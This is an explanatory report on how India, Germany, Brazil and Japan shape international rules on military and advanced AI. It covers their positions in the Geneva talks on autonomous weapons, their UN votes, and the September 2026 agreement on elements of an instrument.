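# The role of India, Germany, Brazil and Japan in international rules on military and advanced AI

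## Which countries are meant and where AI rules are made

India, Germany, Brazil and Japan are four large states that take part in most international talks on artificial intelligence (AI). None of them builds the leading AI models, and none comes near the United States or China in military power. The talks cover military AI and advanced AI. Military AI is any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to targeting. Its most disputed form is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models and their successors. No worldwide treaty deals specifically with either subject, and governments disagree about whether one should.

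India, Germany, Brazil and Japan have some influence over international rules on military and advanced AI. They vote and draft in the talks, host some of them, supply materials and equipment that AI hardware needs, and regulate markets where foreign AI companies want to sell. Since 2004 they have also backed one another's bids for permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which is why diplomats call them the G4. That campaign is unrelated to AI, and the four do not act as a bloc outside it.

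### Emerging powers and middle powers

Commentators often call such countries "emerging powers", but the term fits some better than others. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists India and Brazil among "emerging market and developing economies" and Germany and Japan among "advanced economies". It also lists China and Russia as emerging, so the term does not distinguish the four countries from the great powers. The IMF says it applies no strict criteria when classifying economies.

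India best fits the description of a rising power. The IMF expects its economy to grow by 7 per cent in 2026 and to pass Japan's in 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *India expected to overtake Japan as world's 4th largest economy in 2027* (2026). The IMF had earlier forecast that India would pass Japan in 2025, which did not happen. Brazil is a harder case because its growth is more a recovery than a rise. It ranks tenth in 2026 and should climb to eighth in 2027, according to the IMF forecasts in Grupo AMANHÃ's *Brasil poderá ser 8ª maior economia do mundo em 2027* (2026), but it was already seventh from 2010 to 2014.

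Germany and Japan are old industrial powers with slow growth, 1.3 and 0.7 per cent in 2026, but their military role is new. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), found that German military spending rose by 24 per cent in 2025 and by 118 per cent over the decade from 2016. German spending passed 2 per cent of GDP for the first time since 1990, and the government has pledged 3.5 per cent by 2029. To pay for this, Germany exempted military spending above 1 per cent of GDP from its constitutional limit on borrowing. Japanese spending grew by 61 per cent over the same decade and reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2025, the highest share since 1958. The equipment Japan bought that year was largely for long-range strikes and surveillance. Brazil's military budget grew by only 1.6 per cent in real terms in ten years, despite a jump in 2025.

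"Middle power" describes all four better. It means a state that has influence in trade, diplomacy or technology but cannot set world rules alone. The great powers are the United States and China, plus Russia in military matters. Russia counts as a great power there because of its nuclear arsenal, its Security Council veto and its military budget of about $190 billion, although the IMF expects its economy to be smaller than Brazil's in 2027.

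The term "middle power" is decades old, but it came back into wide use after the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, made it the theme of a speech at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) argued that great powers can act alone for now because they have the markets, armed forces and leverage to dictate terms, while middle powers that negotiate one at a time with a dominant state bargain from weakness and compete to be the most accommodating. "If we're not at the table, we're on the menu," Carney told the audience. Carney proposed "variable geometry", meaning a different coalition for each issue. Carney gave AI one sentence, saying that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). In Germany, Internationale Politik's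 *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) called the speech the best account yet by a Western head of government of how middle powers can find their way, but asked for more realism and honesty.

Carney did not settle which countries count as middle powers, and others group them differently. *Pivotal Powers 2024* (de Hoop Scheffer, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2024), written for the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, selects seven "pivotal" middle powers of the Global South, including Brazil and India. Germany and Japan are excluded by design, although the foreword concedes that many European countries are not great powers either. On military AI, *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (Soliman, 2025) counts India as a middle power alongside Turkey, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but mentions Brazil only as part of the Global South.

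These lists differ mostly in the alignment of the countries they name. India abstained in March 2022 when the General Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which de Hoop Scheffer and colleagues attribute to its long habit of staying out of great-power conflicts. Brazil applies only sanctions that the Security Council has authorised. Germany and Japan are treaty allies of the United States. A coalition of all four would therefore combine two states that depend on American protection with two that avoid taking sides, and it is unclear whether Carney's "common ground" extends that far. However, in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the SIPRI researcher Diego Lopes da Silva attributes the rise in military spending by Japan and other US allies in the region partly to growing uncertainty over American support.

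### The four beside the United States and China

The GDP figures in the table are IMF forecasts for 2026 at market exchange rates. Those for the United States and China come from Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), those for Japan and India from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026), and Brazil's from Grupo AMANHÃ. These forecasts date from October 2026. Germany's is an April forecast published by Upstox, an Indian brokerage. The defence spending figures are SIPRI's for 2025. The NPT is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five states as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

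| Country | GDP, 2026 | Defence spending, 2025 | Nuclear status | Alliances | AI models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32.64 trillion | $954 billion | Nuclear power under the NPT | NATO; treaties with Japan, South Korea and others | Strongest public models |
| China | $21.55 trillion | $336 billion (estimate) | Nuclear power under the NPT | Defence treaty with North Korea | Best open-weight models |
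| Germany | $5.45 trillion (April forecast) | $114 billion | No weapons of its own; hosts American ones | NATO, EU | None at the frontier; Black Forest Labs makes image models |
| Japan | $4.34 trillion | $62.2 billion | No weapons; under US nuclear protection | Security treaty with the United States | None at the frontier; smaller developers such as Sakana AI |
| India | $4.06 trillion | $92.1 billion | Nuclear-armed, outside the NPT | No mutual defence pact | None at the frontier; smaller developers such as Sarvam AI |
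| Brazil | $2.6 trillion | $23.9 billion | No weapons | Rio Treaty of 1947 with the United States and other American states | None at the frontier; smaller developers such as Maritaca AI |

The last column is the most uneven. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind. A rule on frontier models would therefore apply almost entirely to companies outside the four countries.

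The United States, China and Russia accounted for 51 per cent of world military spending in 2025 (SIPRI, 2026). India, Germany, Brazil and Japan together accounted for about 10 per cent, less than China alone, even though Germany ranked fourth in the world and India fifth.

The four countries look larger when measured by trade, output and population. Together, according to IMF figures for 2025, they accounted for about 12.4 per cent of the world's exports, slightly more than China. They also produced 16.8 per cent of world output after adjustment for local prices, compared with 14.6 per cent for the United States, and had nearly a quarter of the world's people. India accounts for about half of that output and most of the people, and Germany for almost half of the exports. The four have no common position, but these totals show what they could bring to one.

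### Where the great powers start

The United States rejects centralised global governance of AI. On 6 November 2025, the First Committee, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution urged states to address the opportunities and risks of the technology and provided for a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that this time it voted no, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. American diplomats explained that the resolution could be a first step towards a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". Because a three-day meeting involves no such control, the United States was evidently objecting to what the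 resolution might lead to rather than to its content.

The same day, the United States also opposed a resolution on the risks of building AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The abstentions suggest that agreement falls sharply when a text covers nuclear forces.

Russia opposes new binding law on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats argue that international humanitarian law, the existing law on conduct in war, already covers these weapons.

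China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and in 2025 proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. It is more reserved about rules on weapons. Since 2018 its diplomats have spoken of banning fully autonomous weapons, but they define these so narrowly that a ban might cover few real systems. For example, a weapon would count only if nobody could stop it once it had started. China abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

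The United States objects to new institutions and Russia to new law, while China welcomes new institutions but wants to keep the law narrow. No single concession by India, Germany, Brazil and Japan would therefore satisfy all three.

### The forums

Governments discuss military AI mainly in three places. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties meet in Geneva. Nearly 130 states belong, including the four countries and all three great powers, and they can add legally binding protocols to the treaty. Decisions require consensus, so any participating state can block one. This applies even to the mandate, which sets what negotiators must produce and by when, and in 2026 the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended with a weaker mandate than the majority wanted.

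All 193 UN members sit in the First Committee, and each has one vote. A text needs only a simple majority, so no single state can block it, and the United States was outvoted in 2025. But the committee's resolutions, which go on to the full General Assembly, are only recommendations. The Assembly can also vote to open treaty negotiations without waiting for the talks in Geneva.

REAIM, the summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and in the Spanish city of A Coruña in 2026. The hosts invite governments and prepare a text with them, and each government then chooses whether to endorse it. Endorsement creates no legal duty, and governments can endorse the text even if others refuse. According to Soliman, more than 90 countries attended the Seoul summit and 61 endorsed its text.

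Talks on advanced AI are held in separate venues. The AI summits started at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The summits have no fixed membership, and the host government chooses the theme and the guest list. Each state decides whether to endorse the closing statement.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in 2025, both limited to non-military AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting open to all UN members, companies and civil society, and it ends with a summary by its chairs. Neither body can adopt rules that bind states.

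Germany and Japan also prepare positions in the G7, with the United States, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Canada. The European Union takes part as well. India and Brazil do the same in BRICS, with Russia, China, South Africa and newer members including Iran, Egypt and Indonesia. Both groups decide by consensus under a chair that changes every year, and neither can make law for its members. De Hoop Scheffer and colleagues found that Brazil sees small groups as a way to advance plans that have stalled in the large institutions.

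### Binding texts and how they take effect

These forums mostly produce political documents, such as declarations in which states endorse principles without taking on legal obligations. A government can endorse a declaration within days, without asking its parliament, and can drop it as easily. A treaty or protocol creates duties under international law, which other parties can invoke if a state breaks them. It may also provide for verification, which lets parties check that others comply, though many treaties have little or none.

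A treaty takes effect in stages. Negotiators first adopt the text, by consensus or by vote depending on the forum. States then sign it. A state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it is not yet bound by the terms. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and it usually follows approval at home. In Germany, Japan and Brazil, a major treaty needs the consent of parliament. In India, the government can ratify on its own, but parliament must act if the treaty requires a change in domestic law. In the United States, the Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, which has kept the country out of several treaties that its presidents signed.

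The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty starts to bind only the states that have ratified it. Each treaty sets its own threshold. A new CCW protocol needs just 20 states to notify their consent and takes effect six months later, so the hard part in Geneva is getting the text adopted. The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by a large majority in 1996, but the treaty is still not in force thirty years later because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Those states include the four and all three great powers. Germany, Japan and Brazil have ratified, but India never signed, the United States and China signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

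## What India, Brazil, Germany and Japan want from rules on military AI

India, Brazil, Germany and Japan agree that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that people must be responsible for what these weapons do. They disagree about how much a new agreement should add. Brazil wants a binding treaty, and Germany wants to ban some systems and regulate the others. Japan has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons but is buying drones in large numbers. India would accept rules only on the use of a narrow class of weapons.

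### India

Indian governments are wary of arms control that might limit what they can do against China or Pakistan, two nuclear-armed neighbours with which India has disputed borders. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops in 2020. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. In November 2026 only India and Israel voted against a UN First Committee draft on regional arms control, which Pakistan and Belarus had proposed and 180 states supported (The New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026).

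India's defence ministry set up a council and a project agency for military AI in 2019 and presented 75 AI products in 2022. In 2024 the armed forces published a framework for testing whether AI systems are reliable, secure and transparent enough to use. Much of this work concerns surveillance, intelligence and logistics, but the army also buys Indian-made loitering munitions.

India and other CCW states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in the Group of Governmental Experts. Ray (2024) told the group in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts* that India favours binding arms control treaties as a matter of principle, but considered it too early to negotiate one on autonomous weapons. India could meanwhile support a political text based on the guiding principles the group had already agreed.

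India sets out its position most fully in a working paper of 16 May 2025, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (UN document CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.3). The paper appeared six days after the ceasefire with Pakistan, but Indian diplomats had taken most of the same positions in March, so the fighting does not explain them. India starts from the view that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and concludes that international rules should cover a weapon's use and effects, not its components or underlying technology.

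India argued in its *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) that humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, so applying its duties to design and development goes beyond its purpose. India also argued that doing so would stigmatise technology and slow research. The argument about purpose is weaker for most other countries than for India, because the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to check the legality of a new weapon while they are developing it. Brazil, Germany and Japan have joined that protocol, but India has not.

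India also wants the framework to cover only lethal systems designed for use against people. It counts a weapon as lethal only if it is both built and used to kill. The Israeli Harpy drone, which is about as autonomous as any weapon in service, flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives on the source without further help from an operator. India's framework would not cover the Harpy, even if it killed a radar's crew, because its makers designed it to destroy radars.

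The paper then excludes most of the remaining systems by distinguishing three degrees of human involvement. A human "in the loop" approves each strike, a human "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can stop it, and a weapon with a human "out of the loop" does everything alone. India regards a weapon as fully autonomous only if no human is in or on the loop while it identifies, selects and engages a target. The Indian delegation explained in March that human involvement in just one of these functions would put a weapon outside the agreement. India would exclude uncrewed vehicles and all systems already in service with a human in or on the loop.

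For the few weapons left, India supports a ban on using fully autonomous systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Using such a weapon is already illegal, because the law forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The ban would confirm this duty and could make it more precise, but it would not prohibit any weapon that an army may lawfully use today. Fully autonomous weapons that can comply would remain legal, and each state would implement regulations on their use according to its own policies. The paper does not provide for international inspection.

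The paper presents safeguards such as automatic deactivation, rigorous testing and operator training as voluntary best practices. In March the delegation had also asked the group to replace "should" with "states are encouraged to" in the section on reducing risks. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by the New Delhi think tank MP-IDSA, describes the Indian approach as one of flexible, voluntary commitments. That description fits the working paper, but it is hard to reconcile with the preference for binding treaties that Ray expressed a year earlier.

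India did ask for one stronger rule, which would hold governments accountable if they help terrorists obtain autonomous weapons. India probably had Pakistan in mind.

### Human judgement or human control

Many governments, including Brazil's, want a rule requiring "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. India prefers "human judgement". The United States also uses that term in its policy on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012.

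The choice between the two terms can affect which weapons the rules allow. Control suggests that a person can still affect the weapon after launch, for example by redirecting it or calling off the attack. Judgement can end before launch, when a commander decides that a particular weapon is acceptable for a particular area and length of time. If jamming cuts the radio link to a drone on its way to a target, a strict rule on control might require the drone to abort. A rule on judgement could let it continue if the commander had foreseen the loss of contact and still judged the attack lawful.

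In the March 2025 session, India asked the group to delete "human control" throughout the draft. Its delegates called both "control" and "judgement" subjective and hard to measure, but argued that judgement is the broader term because people use judgement to exercise control. They added that states had not agreed on a principle of human control and that software can also exercise control.

The chair tried to settle the matter by combining the terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a statement of 2 September, India (2025) objected that the group had accepted "judgement" in 2019 and "control" in 2023 separately, and that joining them might create new duties for weapon design or use. India was "not entirely opposed" to the phrase, but did not want it to require continuous human involvement. It held that decisions during design, programming and mission planning could satisfy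 the phrase.

This fits poorly with the rest of India's position. If the human judgement that makes a weapon lawful can be exercised during design and programming, rules limited to use would not cover that stage. Other states would have to trust that Indian engineers and officers had exercised that judgement.

India has a point that "control" is vague, however. An operator who has a few seconds to veto each of several dozen strikes is formally in control but has little time to judge any of them. A useful rule would have to specify what the person must know, how long they have to decide and what they can still change, which neither word does by itself.

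### Brazil

Brazil last fought a war with a neighbour in 1870. Its armed forces now focus mainly on guarding a land border of almost 17,000 kilometres, stopping smuggling and illegal mining in the Amazon, and protecting offshore oil fields. The army's Sisfron programme links radars, cameras and communications along the border, and the navy has long planned a similar system for the waters off the coast. The army has also bought the Nauru 1000C, a Brazilian-made surveillance drone. AI can help sort the data these systems collect, but none of these tasks depends on weapons that choose their own targets.

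Brazil has called for a binding treaty since 2018, when it, Austria and Chile asked for a negotiating mandate. It has since spoken for a wider group of states that are ready to negotiate. A Brazilian ambassador, Flávio Soares Damico, chaired the Geneva group in 2022 and 2023. The group agreed on the word "control" while he was chair, and India now wants to keep that word separate from "judgement".

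Brazil bases its case for a treaty on humanitarian law. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Both duties depend on the circumstances of each attack, and Brazilian diplomats argue that only people can make these decisions and answer for them. Existing law does not specify how much control people must have over a weapon they use. Each defence ministry can therefore decide for itself, and India's definition shows how far one government can narrow the subject. A treaty would set a common minimum and would be harder for governments to abandon than a political declaration.

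Brazil also has little to lose from a treaty. It has no large autonomous arsenal and no enemy against which it needs one, and an arms race in these weapons would leave it further behind the great powers. Having little to lose weakens its bargaining position, because it cannot offer to give up anything that the United States or Russia fears. Ray made a related objection in 2024, without naming any country. He argued that talk of prohibitions has to be connected to "military reality" to be credible, because armies already use weapons with autonomous features on an unprecedented scale.

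Besides calling for prohibition, Brazil led a resolution with Norway in 2025 to set up a group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. It passed by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament monitoring group. The United States voted against it because of the cost. India voted in favour but forced separate votes on four paragraphs, partly because it wanted the experts to decide by consensus.

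### Germany

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has changed German defence policy more than any event since reunification. Germany has raised defence spending and is permanently stationing a brigade of about 5,000 people in Lithuania, its first such deployment abroad since the Second World War. The Bundestag approved armed drones only in 2022, after years of dispute. Germany has since ordered loitering munitions from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark, initially for the brigade in Lithuania. Helsing's HX-2 uses onboard software to navigate and follow a target when jamming has cut its radio link. The company says a human stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions.

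In their coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021, German governments rejected weapons beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban. Germany pursues this through the two-tier approach, which it proposed in 2022 with France and several other European states.

The upper tier prohibits lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and outside a responsible chain of command. States would promise not to develop or use them. All other autonomous weapons fall into the lower tier. Armies may have them, but must keep appropriate human control, name people who are responsible, test the systems and take steps to reduce risks such as unintended engagements. These duties apply from a weapon's design through its use.

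The Indian proposal would also ban some weapons and regulate others. But India would judge a weapon only by whether an army can use it lawfully, rather than by whether humans control it, as Germany would. Germany would also restrict development, which India refuses to do. The two delegations could still work on the same text. In March 2025 Germany proposed adding the words "once activated" to the definition of an autonomous weapon, and India supported this. The addition makes clear that a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person switched it on.

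The two-tier approach is a compromise, and its effect depends on which weapons negotiators ban and which they only regulate. The International Committee of the Red Cross also recommends two tiers, but it would ban every autonomous weapon that targets people and every one whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The German version is much narrower and would ban only weapons that nobody commands. Few armies want such weapons, so the ban may affect almost nothing that they plan to buy.

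This is also why Germany can rearm without contradicting its own proposal. A loitering munition with a supervising operator belongs in the lower tier. Avoiding a contradiction may become harder, because jamming in Ukraine has given an advantage to drones that need less contact with their operators. If German forces come to rely on drones that complete attacks alone, "appropriate" human control would have to mean a decision before launch, which is close to the Indian view. The EU's AI Act will not settle the question, because it does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes.

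### Japan

Japan faces China, North Korea and Russia, and its 2022 security strategy called China its greatest strategic challenge. It is also short of troops. In fiscal year 2023 the Self-Defense Forces signed up only about half the recruits they wanted, and around a tenth of their posts are vacant. The population of recruiting age is shrinking, so higher pay can only partly fix the shortage.

The defence ministry treats AI partly as an answer to this shortage. Its first AI policy, from July 2024, named seven areas of use, including target detection, intelligence analysis, command, logistics and uncrewed vehicles. The government has set aside about 100 billion yen in its 2026 budget for SHIELD, a plan to defend the coast with large numbers of aerial, surface and underwater drones.

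Japan has repeatedly told other governments that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that work without human involvement. In the same statements, it defends less autonomous weapons, arguing that they can reduce human error and save labour. The pledge therefore leaves room for the drones Japan wants, but how much depends on what "human involvement" means, particularly for a group of drones that one operator cannot follow individually.

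Guidelines that Japan's defence ministry published in June 2025 turn part of the pledge into a procedure for research and development. Officials first classify each project's risk by whether the AI influences the equipment's destructive function. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review to check that the equipment can comply with humanitarian law and is not a fully autonomous lethal weapon. A technical review then covers issues such as human control and reliability. A project that fails review should not go ahead.

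India argues that international rules should not cover the development of military AI, but Japan reviews this work voluntarily under its own guidelines. The guidelines bind only Japan, and the ministry that wrote them can change them. They also concern Japanese development projects, but Japan buys much of its equipment from the United States.

In Geneva, Japan has kept its position close to that of the United States. In 2023 it joined the United States, Britain, Australia and others in proposing draft articles that would ban autonomous weapons whose use cannot comply with humanitarian law and set out measures for other autonomous weapons. Japan's diplomats prefer rules that the main military powers can accept. Japan and Brazil differ more on this than on human control.

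### Votes at the United Nations

The table shows votes on three subjects, with totals for states in favour, against and abstaining. The 2023 totals come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the 2024 totals from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), and the 2025 totals from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

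| Resolution | Total | India | Brazil | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2024 | 161–3–13 | Abstained | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI, General Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
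| AI in nuclear command (80/23), General Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |

Brazil, Germany and Japan have all voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons, though they want different things from the talks in Geneva. A yes vote is weak evidence that a government wants a treaty, because the resolutions have asked for reports and further talks, which countries can support whether they want a ban, a code of conduct or more time.

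India is the only one of the four to change its vote on autonomous weapons, and it moved towards the majority. The United States went from supporting the resolution in 2023 to opposing it in 2025, so a wish to follow Washington cannot explain India's change.

### Why India changed its vote

India may have changed its policy, or the sponsors may have changed the text until India could accept it. India's explanations of vote support the second reading better.

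The 2024 resolution provided for new talks in New York that included all states for the first time, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reported. The campaign, which wants a ban, welcomed this, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) took the large majority as a sign that states should start negotiating a treaty. In its explanation of vote, however, India (2024) called the CCW the appropriate forum, criticised parallel mandates as a duplication of effort, and said it had abstained on two operative paragraphs for that reason.

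In 2025 the sponsors of the draft United Nations resolution only encouraged further exchanges between states. They returned the main work to the parties to the CCW in Geneva, asking them to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". India voted yes and thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns (India, 2025). Its diplomats repeated, in almost the same words they had used when they abstained a year earlier, that the CCW was the right forum because it balances military necessity with humanitarian needs.

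India's approach to landmines helps explain why it values the CCW. India has not joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and its diplomats cite the defence needs of states with long borders. But it belongs to the CCW protocol on mines, which restricts them without banning them all. Under that protocol India stopped making mines that detectors cannot find, and it has suspended mine exports. A similar protocol on autonomous weapons would let India accept some limits and keep the weapons it considers necessary. Because the CCW works by consensus, India could block a text that went further.

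India's position also shifted somewhat. In 2024 Ray thought negotiations were premature, but in 2025 India voted for a text that named them as the goal. India also softened its opposition to including human rights law, which it believes does not belong in the First Committee. In 2023 it cast the only vote against a paragraph affirming that human rights law, humanitarian law and the UN Charter apply to autonomous weapons. In 2024 it again cast the only vote against a paragraph on human rights and criminal law, but in 2025 it abstained on a paragraph about human rights law.

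These changes are modest, and India gives up little by accepting a goal without a date in a forum where it has a veto. The evidence therefore suggests that the softer text was the main cause. The resolution passed again in October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number in favour, but the total does not show how India voted. A proposal to negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly, where India would have no veto, would be a better test of its position. The Geneva talks have not forced India to choose. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that their outcome in November 2026 left open whether future measures would be binding.

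### AI in nuclear command

Resolution 80/23 divided the four differently. Mexico led work on the resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. Brazil supported the text, and *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025) lists Brazil as an additional sponsor. Brazil has no nuclear weapons and is not protected by an ally's, so the demand did not constrain its own defence.

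India abstained although it agrees with the resolution's central idea. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) stated that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the resolution also covers command and communications systems, which collect warnings, process information and pass on orders. India said that AI could improve these systems, that states lacked a common understanding of the concepts involved and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

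Deterrence is another plausible reason, though they did not mention it. India wants China and Pakistan to believe that its forces could respond even after an attack. AI that detects an attack sooner or keeps communications working would support that belief. A UN demand for human control, however, might later lead to questions about how the Indian system works.

Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, also abstained. According to the United Nations' transcript of the *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate praised Mexico's consultations and said Japan abstained because the risks and opportunities of AI need to be balanced. The delegate's explanation did not mention the United States either. Japan's other votes that autumn suggest it was trying to satisfy two audiences. It supported a resolution on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, citing its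 experience of the atomic bombings, but opposed one promoting the treaty that bans them, because it considers engagement with nuclear-armed states necessary. By abstaining on AI, Japan sided with neither Mexico, whose concern it shares, nor the United States, which voted no.

Germany did not explain its abstention separately. It is buying F-35 aircraft to carry the American nuclear bombs stored on its soil, and its three nuclear-armed NATO allies, the United States, Britain and France, all voted against the resolution. Germany has also coordinated with other American allies on similar texts. In 2024 it joined *Explanation of Vote on Humanitarian Consequences of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement that Larsen (2024) delivered for 20 countries, all treaty allies of the United States. Alliance policy is therefore the most likely reason for the abstention, although concern about the wording cannot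 be ruled out.

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, but later voted against a resolution with a similar aim. The dispute was therefore only partly about whether humans should make those decisions. Nuclear-armed states seem more willing to make this promise themselves than to let the General Assembly demand it.

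Like the sponsors of that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, Mexico had softened its text to gain support, but it had less success. Egypt said it regretted that the resolution had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-armed states had still not supported it. Six of the nine voted against it. Switzerland voted yes but thought the text could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. India and Japan gave a similar concern as their reason for abstaining.

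## How the autonomous weapons talks turned a majority into a weaker mandate

By September 2026 more than half of the CCW's parties were ready to negotiate an agreement on autonomous weapons. In November all 128 parties met in Geneva to decide whether to start, but they agreed only to "elaborate" a text and left its legal status open. Brazil had organised much of the majority, and Germany belonged to it. Russia and the United States did most to weaken the result, and the consensus rule let them do so without winning a vote.

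### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

The Group of Governmental Experts works under mandates that the CCW's parties have to renew. In December 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the group's report, CCW (2022). Stop Killer Robots called that mandate ambiguous and complained that, after eight years of discussion, the group would meet for only ten days in 2022.

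In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the nature of that instrument (CCW, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same draft. The group's Dutch chair called the wording a "carefully crafted formula" in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement to other UN members. This wording put off the dispute over legal force until the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, when the group had to report.

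The chair collected the elements in a "rolling text" and revised it as the sessions went on. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus", but it begins with the condition that nothing is agreed until everything is. A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph in one session and reopen it in the last. This favoured governments that were content to end without a text.

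At the September 2025 session, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition only for the sake of consensus would damage the discussions for decades. The United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which describes the exchange, concluded that states would have to choose between a strong instrument and one that everybody accepted.

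### Brazil's statement and the growth of a majority

At the same session Brazil spoke for 42 states, including Germany, France, Italy, Mexico, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties, including Brazil, and three observers. They considered the rolling text unfinished but good enough as a basis for negotiations.

In November 2025 the statement became a working paper, which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of 44 states. India and Japan appear on neither list. The paper endorses the two-tier approach that Germany had promoted and welcomes the growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase India had objected to that September. Because it calls for negotiations on "an instrument" rather than a protocol, Germany and other undecided governments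 could sign it without committing themselves to a treaty.

Pakistan signed even though it has many of the same security concerns as India, so fear of a hostile neighbour does not by itself stop a government from signing such a text. Pakistan may, however, expect to gain more than India from limits on these weapons, since India has the larger economy and defence industry.

Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text grew quickly in 2026. According to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks government positions, 46 states were in favour at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, partly through a statement by the African Group. Brazil delivered an updated statement for 47 states at the group's final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September. By then the total had reached 76 states, of which 70 were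 parties to the CCW, or about 55 per cent of its membership.

These states had endorsed drafts that circulated from May 2025 until the final session opened, but the group adopted a different text when the session closed.

### The elements of September 2026

According to a UN transcript, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a breakthrough. It was at least the first time that all parties, including Russia and the United States, had accepted a full set of elements.

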